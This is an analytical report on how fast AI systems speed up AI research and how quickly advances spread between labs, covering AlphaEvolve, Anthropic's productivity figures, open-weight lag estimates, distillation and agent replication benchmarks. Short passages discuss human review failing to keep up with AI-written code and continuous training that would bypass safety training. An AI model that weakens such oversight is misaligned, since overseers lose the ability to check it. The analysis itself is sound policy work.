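Anthropic's post and Cunningham and colleagues' paper contain enough dates for a short series of Anthropic's models.

| Date | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released alongside the coding agent Claude Code |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Took the coding test that Anthropic runs at each release |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's best model at the time |
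| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Research staff polled on using it |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | System card published |

The gaps from one model to the next are roughly three, six and five months. The true intervals are shorter, because the series leaves out models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These gaps don't establish that the cycle has shrunk from Forethought's one to two years to a few months. Forethought was probably thinking of bigger steps, and we can't tell from a version number whether a model began with a new pretraining run or with more post-training of an old one.

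Even a list restricted to full training runs would make the cycle look shorter than it is, because projects overlap. Suppose a company starts work on a new model every three months and takes twelve months to get each one from first experiments to its researchers. It releases a model every three months, but each new model can help from the beginning only with the project starting that day, which will finish a year later. The other three projects have three, six and nine months left. The new model can speed up their debugging and post-training, but their designers have already made many of the important choices with older models.

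Generation time at this company therefore ranges from a few months to a year, depending on what kind of help the new model gives. If the company doubled the number of projects and started one every six weeks, it would release models twice as often, but the full cycle would still take twelve months.

Gains in measured capability don't reveal the cycle's length either. Anthropic reports that its best models could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. That eightfold rise could have come from three four-month cycles or a single one-year cycle.

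### AlphaEvolve, a model that sped up its own training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the clearest early case of a model helping to train its successors. It introduced an agent in which two Gemini models propose changes to a program. The smaller model generates many ideas, and the larger one contributes fewer but better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each program, and the best go into a database that the models draw on for their next attempts. The method works only on problems where software can score the results.

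AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that multiplies large blocks of numbers during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the blocks into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The automated experiments took days, while expert engineers would have needed weeks for this kind of optimisation.

So Gemini improved the training of Gemini, but the gain was tiny. On a three-month run, 1% is about 22 hours. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress delivers a gain of that size about every three days. The numbers also imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so an infinitely fast version would have saved less than five days of the run. (These comparisons are calculations from the published figures.)

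The 2025 AlphaEvolve paper described the gains as moderate and reported that the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. The search took days, so most of that time must have been spent on other things.

Another discovery, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It freed up machines as soon as Google deployed it, without needing a new training run. Google had used the rule for more than a year before announcing it, so outsiders who could have copied the idea waited much longer to benefit than Google's own researchers.

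The following year, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In two days, the agent also found better cache replacement policies, the rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. But the cycle is still slow for chips. In May 2025, Google said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit changes was going into an upcoming TPU. In May 2026, its chief scientist Jeff Dean was still describing an AlphaEvolve circuit, possibly the same one, as part of the "next-generation" chips.

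The gains seem to be smaller where people had already done more optimisation. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, while the gain for Gemini was 1%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if specialists had spent years making Gemini's training more efficient and nobody had done the same at Klarna.

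Cunningham and colleagues model this pattern, which they call a growth spurt. When AI speeds up progress on only some of the algorithms that training depends on, overall progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, because the other algorithms account for a growing share of the total cost. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed.

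### What faster work does to the whole cycle

Anthropic's figures cover far more of the research process than AlphaEvolve's do. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the March poll, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

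None of these numbers measures how much shorter the research cycle became. At the invented company described earlier, an idea spends two months in tests, one in integration, three in training and one in evaluation. If AI makes the tests and integration four times as fast, the seven months become four and three quarters. If AI makes them instantaneous, four months remain, so the cycle is less than twice as fast even though the company's engineers could truthfully report enormous gains.

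Speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts a larger share of the total, an effect engineers know as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on proposed changes. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. That is useful, but dropping human review on the basis of that result would be risky.

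Anthropic's experiments on research itself are harder to interpret. At each release, the company asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the task has a fixed goal and an instant score, like the tasks AlphaEvolve works on. Code at the frontier leaves much less room for a 52-fold gain, as the Gemini result shows.

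In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In Burtsev's terms, at least some of the gain was lost rather than delayed, so faster agents wouldn't have recovered that part.

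People still have an advantage in choosing what to do, but it may be narrowing. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these percentages are weak evidence of who is better overall, but the rise between models is more informative. Better choices shorten the cycle because they reduce the number of experiments a company has to run, and experiments use most of its research computing power.

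Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses. The company presumably thinks the labour is worth the chips, which could otherwise run experiments, but the figure doesn't show how much faster research has become.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

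Cunningham and colleagues used numbers like these to estimate, by multiplying three quantities, that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%.

1. **The return to research effort.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.
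2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.7. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the unknown, and the paper has almost no direct evidence for it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the third quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point.

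The 9% comes from Anthropic's poll. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no boost in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and a fourfold boost by 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold boost works out to a compounding gain of about 9% per point. Taken at face value, that makes the reproduction number about 0.56.

The 9% figure is a self-reported estimate for one model (Mythos Preview) divided by the index gain of another (Opus 4.8), not something anyone has observed. It also treats a boost to people's output as a boost to all research effort, although experiments also need chips. One estimate in the paper attributes about a third of the cost of training models to researchers' pay. If AI quadrupled only researchers' output, and that output counted for a third of research effort, the gain per point would be about 3% and the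 reproduction number about 0.2.

Other corrections push the figure up. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the first eight points raised output by only 20% and the last eight did the rest, the recent gain would be about 16% per point, right around the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends heavily on which estimate of how fast algorithms improve is used in the first step, and the paper lists several. The thresholds below come from the paper's formula, with research effort still tripling every year.

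| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the paper) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of training | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% is already above the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase would raise the threshold, because it means research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes. If running models for coding made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace, the 15% threshold would rise to about 21%, and the 7% threshold to about 10%. But the formula is reliable only when growth is steady, and a 100-fold jump in six months isn't steady.

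The difference between small and frontier models in the table raises another problem. If algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips might keep finding better methods but lack the computing power to benefit from them. The second step would then overstate what algorithms can achieve by themselves. However, the calculation also leaves out the money loop, in which better models bring in revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider that loop slower, but it is already operating at AI companies.

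The paper's central values put the loop below the threshold, but reasonable alternatives give reproduction numbers from about 0.2 to 1.2, so they support only a weak conclusion. METR similarly says in its note on the paper that the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Even a perfect estimate of the reproduction number wouldn't show how long a cycle takes.

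### Delays that companies choose

Some of the feedback delay is deliberate. Interconnects says companies could probably keep training a model while people use it, which would remove the wait for the next release. It identifies control as the obstacle, because a model that changes continuously leaves no time for the usual safety training. Evaluation before internal use is another deliberate delay, which a company could skip to shorten the cycle.

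A pause in development is a larger delay of the same kind, and Anthropic's June post brought the idea up for discussion. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industrywide pause, while The Next Web described a narrower request for a verifiable global mechanism that could slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

How much a pause slows research depends on what is paused. If a company stops a training run for two weeks but its researchers keep testing ideas with the existing model, the next run starts with better methods, so progress is probably delayed by less than two weeks. Stopping researchers from using the newest model slows them the same day. Postponing only the public release does not slow research inside the company, because its staff already have the model.

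The effect of a delay also depends on whether it recurs. A single two-week halt to everything moves the schedule back by two weeks without changing the growth rate, while two extra weeks of evaluation in every cycle lower the growth rate. For the fast developer in Burtsev's model (R = 1.5, s = 10 a year and a delay of 0.3 years), adding two weeks to the delay raises the doubling time of a head start from about eight months to about nine. This slows the developer modestly and gives anyone who wants more time to respond a little more of it. The same two weeks would have a larger effect if cycles were shorter.

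A pause could also be a useful experiment. If a company withdrew its best model from half of its research teams for a few weeks, the difference in output between the two groups would be a far better estimate of the third quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation than any poll. Pausing a training run would reveal much less, because the effect on research would appear only when the delayed model would have been ready, and many other things would have changed by then.

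### What companies would need to publish

Cunningham and colleagues' paper includes a wish list of data that companies could measure and feasibly share. The main requests are:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, from which outsiders could estimate how fast algorithms are improving;
- spending on research staff, on experiments and on running models for research, tracked over time (for the last of these, no public data exist at all);
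- the share of technical advances that AI systems produce;
- a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity.

Some of this, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, would disrupt the work a company most wants to finish. As an easier substitute, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, computing power is the bottleneck, and it would also limit the gains from adding many AI researchers.

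These requests are about loop strength, and hardly any would reveal how long a cycle takes. Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would provide that information, but because projects overlap, a single number could leave out a lot. Dates would be more useful. For each major model, a company could publish when the first experiments began, when pretraining started and finished, when its own researchers got access, and which earlier model they had been using until then. Outsiders could then work out which models had helped to build which, and how long each step took. Most of these dates would be little use to competitors once the model was on sale.

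## How long advances take to reach other organisations

Companies rarely disclose when they learned of a rival's method or how long they took to reproduce it, so most published estimates of capability lag come from comparing finished models. Nearly all of these estimates compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic.

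### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since January 2023. Epoch later put the lag at four months, or 8 points on the index, for January to May 2026.

To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test favours open models, because it counts one as matching the world's best if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled scores. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the average lag is six months.

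The method also starts the clock late. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November with 153.5. If we count back to the last day that GPT-5 was in front, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But OpenAI had already reached that level in August, almost eight and a half months before Moonshot passed it. The longer figure is closer to what matters for the research loop, and even that leaves out the time OpenAI's staff had GPT-5 to themselves before its release. (These lags are calculations from Epoch's published scores.)

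The true gap between open and closed models is probably even larger. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. It also warns that developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though its data was imperfect.

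Lags on narrower tests vary a lot. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures cyber skills using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The most recent figures come from summaries on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Two blog posts, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), used the Artificial Analysis index, another general score.

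| Test | Open-weight model | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Almost 7 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Best available | September 2026 | About 7 |
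| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 |

GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, lags by a different amount on each of the three tests. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, but long attacks also require a model to plan and keep going, which short tasks measure less well.

Kimi K3's general scores were a poor guide to its offensive cyber capability. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Moonshot announced K3 ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took its general scores as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. British and American government evaluators then tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*,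 it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models.

It's hard to say whether the gap is shrinking, because the estimates use different tests and cover different periods. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch's cyber index then gave 6–7 months for a newer model.

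All these figures measure backward lag, the time between the release of a follower's model and that of the older model it matches. The leader cares more about how long its newest advance will go unmatched. scaling01 extrapolated the trend in Chinese models' scores and estimated that these models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. That is about twice K3's backward lag on the same index, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models K3 had caught up with. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it uses a score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's version of the index.

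### How far the leading closed developers trail each other

Epoch's scores and release dates also allow comparisons between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows how long each rival took to release a model that scored at least as high. (Epoch doesn't report these lags, which are calculations from its data.)

| Model to match | Released | Score | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
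| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 3.4 months | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks | – | 2.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | Same day | 2 weeks | – |

These lags are mostly shorter than those of open-weight developers, but small differences in score can change them a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with 149.9 points. If we count that as matching GPT-5, Anthropic's lag falls from 6.0 months to 3.6. Each score is uncertain by several points, so we can't have much confidence in either lag.

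The last row shows that a capability lag can differ from the time a method takes to spread. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the two models scored within a point of each other. Neither company could have copied the other's finished model. They were working in parallel, probably with many of the same published methods and some private ones. The capability lag was zero, but a private method invented at one company could still have taken a year to reach the other.

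### How GPT-3 spread

Measuring transmission itself requires following a single advance from one organisation to the next. Ben Cottier did this in 2022 for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. But Meta was the first organisation to deliberately replicate GPT-3, and it published its model, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same design as the original, is trained from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

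DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data they needed to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they were delayed because they hadn't realised how useful such models were, or how predictably making them larger would improve them. For most other organisations, the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise. He estimates that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

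Waiting made GPT-3 much cheaper to replicate. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and Meta about $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient, and more tools and advice on training large models were public by then. His ranges are wide, but a follower short of money can gain by letting others go first. The resulting delay is then weak evidence of how hard the method is to copy.

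Secrecy also slowed the spread of advances. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. DeepMind took 11 months to produce a better model than GPT-3, counting from when OpenAI could have published.

Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, another organisation would have made one of the same discoveries in about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is an educated guess, but it matters for any policy of secrecy because a company that hides a method can delay its rivals only until they discover it themselves.

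### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the full chain of thought from users.

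Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model and explained how it had trained it. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the first version wrote 16 answers to each question. For maths and coding problems, software checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with each answer's weight equal to

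(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving aside the reward for format, if four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With this method and no human-written examples of reasoning, the model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had much of what it needed for R1 before o1-preview came out. Its researchers had introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization, in February 2024. They built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which came out that December, so they didn't need a new pretraining run. If V3 had still been six months from completion, the same discovery would have taken much longer to reach a product.

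DeepSeek had to establish that rewarding correct final answers on a large scale would produce long, self-correcting chains of thought. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but hadn't disclosed whether it used rewards this simple, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's method or found another way to get a similar result. It is also unclear how much of the work DeepSeek would have done without OpenAI's example.

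OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview may itself have been the most valuable thing the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put far more effort into a problem once a rival shows it can be solved. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1-preview, sometimes using several times less computing power.

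Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. Epoch's article cites hearsay, which it describes as believable, that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that's true, replication took up less than a tenth of the delay. Anthropic would have spent the rest on integration, training, evaluation and deciding when to launch, and faster replication would barely have changed the release date. OpenAI also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so every follower's delay would be longer if we counted from OpenAI's first internal use.

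Followers did not necessarily catch up when they released their first reasoning models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test made up of unusual machine learning problems. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model on this test, but it did not catch up with the closed ones. Earlier, it had taken more than a year for an open-weight model to match GPT-4.

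*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is probably an exaggeration. Coding and running experiments also speed up AI research, so on this view open-weight developers took four months to copy the idea of a reasoning model and well over a year to turn it into a model that could contribute much to that research.

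### How advances travel

Publishing a paper makes replication easier, but other groups can replicate much of an advance without one. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, knowing only the outline of its design. DeepMind published the details in July 2021, on the same day the team published its own system. According to Epoch, the team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may have made the team's system less accurate, though the team also used less computing power.

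Papers help large developers as well as small ones. When DeepSeek published its training method, OpenAI and Google could read it too, and they had more chips to run it on.

Open weights let the recipient skip the training run. Until May 2022, an organisation that wanted its own model like GPT-3 generally had to train one. Meta then made a comparable model, OPT-175B, available, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could download it, subject to Meta's approval. They could study and modify it, but having the weights didn't give them the skills or chips to train the next one. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 was more useful for later research because it included a method along with the weights.

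Developers can also train on the output of a rival's model, which people loosely call distillation. Epoch's 2026 article reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to train its own smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. Of the smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

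Distillation can pass on a lot of capability quickly if the receiving model is large enough. An organisation that copies a leader's model this way still has to build its own reinforcement learning system to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, and it learns little about how the leader trained the original. Epoch weakly guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it.

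Researchers who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as which ideas failed. Nobody seems to have measured how many months this saves their new employers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but higher pay probably draws more of them to the leading companies. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

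Shared tools speed up integration more than they speed up discovery. Cottier ranks open-source software for training large models as the third most important factor that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, after publicity about GPT-3 and donated computing power. He describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the release of data, tools and smaller models gradually makes the main model easier to reproduce, even if its developer never releases it.

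According to Cottier's *Publication decisions for large language models*, companies restrict what they publish to keep a lead in capability, protect commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention and reduce misuse. Cottier also expected other developers to release models because the leaders would not. DeepSeek's R1 later prompted several Chinese rivals to release open models, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed.

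A restricted release blocks distillation as well as imitation. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it as part of Project Glasswing. A competitor that relies on training on Claude's output can't start until it gets access to the model.

### Why a capability lag isn't a transmission delay

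A company that copies methods quickly can still trail far behind if it has too few chips, which is a realistic problem for Chinese developers. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A capability lag can be shorter than the transmission delay even without independent discovery. The follower may have trained its model on the leader's output, so that the model can answer certain questions although the follower hasn't learned how to produce the next improvement. Or the follower may have tuned its model for widely used benchmarks.

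Restrictions on access could help show whether followers keep up by distilling the leading models or by mastering the methods behind them. If leading companies stopped offering their best models to the public, followers that depended on distillation should fall further behind, while those that had mastered the methods should stay roughly as far behind as before. Other things would change too, so the comparison wouldn't be clean, but we would learn more from it about how advances spread than from another set of benchmark scores.

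### Copied methods can help large developers more

A method may also be worth more to the organisation that invented it than to one that copies it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how much computing power various improvements saved at different scales. They trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and LSTMs, the older type they replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

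Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of about 350. Better rules for balancing model size against training data, plus several smaller improvements, bring the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360. For a developer using 10¹⁶ calculations, roughly a millionth as many as those models needed, the total could be a factor of only about 20.

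Between these two points, the gain rises by a factor of about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in computing power (calculated from their figures). If two developers adopt the same methods and one has ten times as much computing power, its advantage in effective computing power grows from tenfold to about 23-fold. In Burtsev's network model, the link from a large laboratory to a small one would then be weaker than a link between two large ones.

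This doesn't apply to most improvements. The later refinements to Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested, so a small developer that copied one would get the full benefit. Nearly three quarters of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to Transformers. The large figures are also extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. A tenfold difference in size between companies might matter much less for the methods they now copy from each other.

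Copied methods may also add less than expected because they overlap with what the follower already uses. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total saving was about 8-fold, compared with about 22-fold if the individual savings had multiplied.

Methods that work best at large scale are also harder to recognise as advances. A small developer that hears about a rival's method will usually try it on a small model first, where the benefit may be modest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could even make small models worse and large ones better. A developer might hear about such a method immediately, test it competently and reject it, then adopt it years later when it can afford a large enough experiment.

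## Experiments on faster replication and integration

Replicating another organisation's method mostly means writing code, running experiments and comparing the results. AI agents can now do all of these, so better AI might shorten the transmission delay. In tests, agents have become much better at research tasks with a known target and a quick way to check the answer. There is less evidence that AI shortens integration. At one software company, developers using AI proposed far more code changes, but each AI-written change took longer to get through review.

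### Rebuilding a method from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch. The agents had 12 hours and one graphics chip. They could browse the web but weren't allowed to look at the original code.

The papers' own authors helped write the marking schemes, which contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total. Some requirements cover whether the code is right, and others cover whether it ran and whether the results match the paper. An agent therefore gets some marks for good code even if its experiments fail.

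In the main set-up, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%, against 13.2% for OpenAI's o1. In a second set-up, agents could not finish early and were told to work piece by piece. o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, these recruits scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the recruits overtook it after about a day. Across all 20 papers, giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 in the second set-up raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

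So those agents worked quickly but got stuck early. An agent that does a quarter of the job in an hour saves researchers much less than a quarter of their time if it leaves them the hardest parts. o1 scored 43.4% when Starace and colleagues graded only the code, which suggests that many of its failures came from running the experiments.

Checking the replications was slow too. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues mostly used an AI judge, which was cheaper but less accurate. A company about to spend months training a model with a copied method would probably want a more reliable check.

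All these scores come from models released by early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Agents have since almost reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which they run the original code and interpret the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected version, the best agent scored 100% and the next four 97.4%. But the test favours papers that are easy to reproduce. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), its tasks come from a collection of projects that mostly worked already, whereas in some fields more than half of results can't be reproduced even with the original data and code.

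When a rival publishes working code, a follower can therefore now run it without much difficulty. Reproducing a method the follower knows only from a description is harder.

### Recovering a known speed-up

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Some of their methods, including a new training algorithm called Muon, also help with much larger models.

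Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into replication tasks. Each agent started with the code for one record and tried to match the next. Its score was the share of the human speed-up it recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If contestants cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets to 9, it scores 50%.

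Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. Zhao and colleagues then described the new record to the agents in several ways. The table gives average scores for two models, with ranges across five ways of organising the agent's search.

| Description of the new record | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Text | 16–26% | 6–10% |
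| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

The form of the description made a big difference. o3-mini recovered about twice as much from pseudocode as from a short paper, while R1 did badly with any single description and much better with all three. But more information didn't always help, since both models did slightly worse when Zhao and colleagues gave them the documentation for a recent software tool that one record relied on.

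They also tested whether an agent could build on its own reproductions of earlier speed-ups, as a follower without access to the leader's code would have to. o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. Starting from its own version, it recovered about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the contestants' code. By the third speed-up, it recovered nothing. Small faults in each reproduction seem to have made the next one harder.

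Copying only part of an advance can be worse than copying all of it late. In the earlier example, two laboratories with internal values of 0.8 and external values of 0.4 have a joint reproduction number of 1.2. If agents made copying instant but recovered only 46% of each advance's value, the joint number would be 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.4, or about 0.98, and small gains would fade. If the copies were late but complete and kept their value, the number would stay at 1.2.

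Newer agents do much better at speeding up training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster NanoGPT training configurations and beat the human baseline. On Anthropic's training-code task, the speed-up rose from 3-fold to 52-fold within a year.

Neither of these is a replication test, because the agents could use any improvement they found. But agents that can find large speed-ups by themselves can probably now recover at least half of the ones people describe to them. Rerunning the 2025 test might not settle this, because the winning code may be in newer models' training data.

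Software can measure the results of both tasks automatically. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of research, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes more resources.

### Research without a known answer

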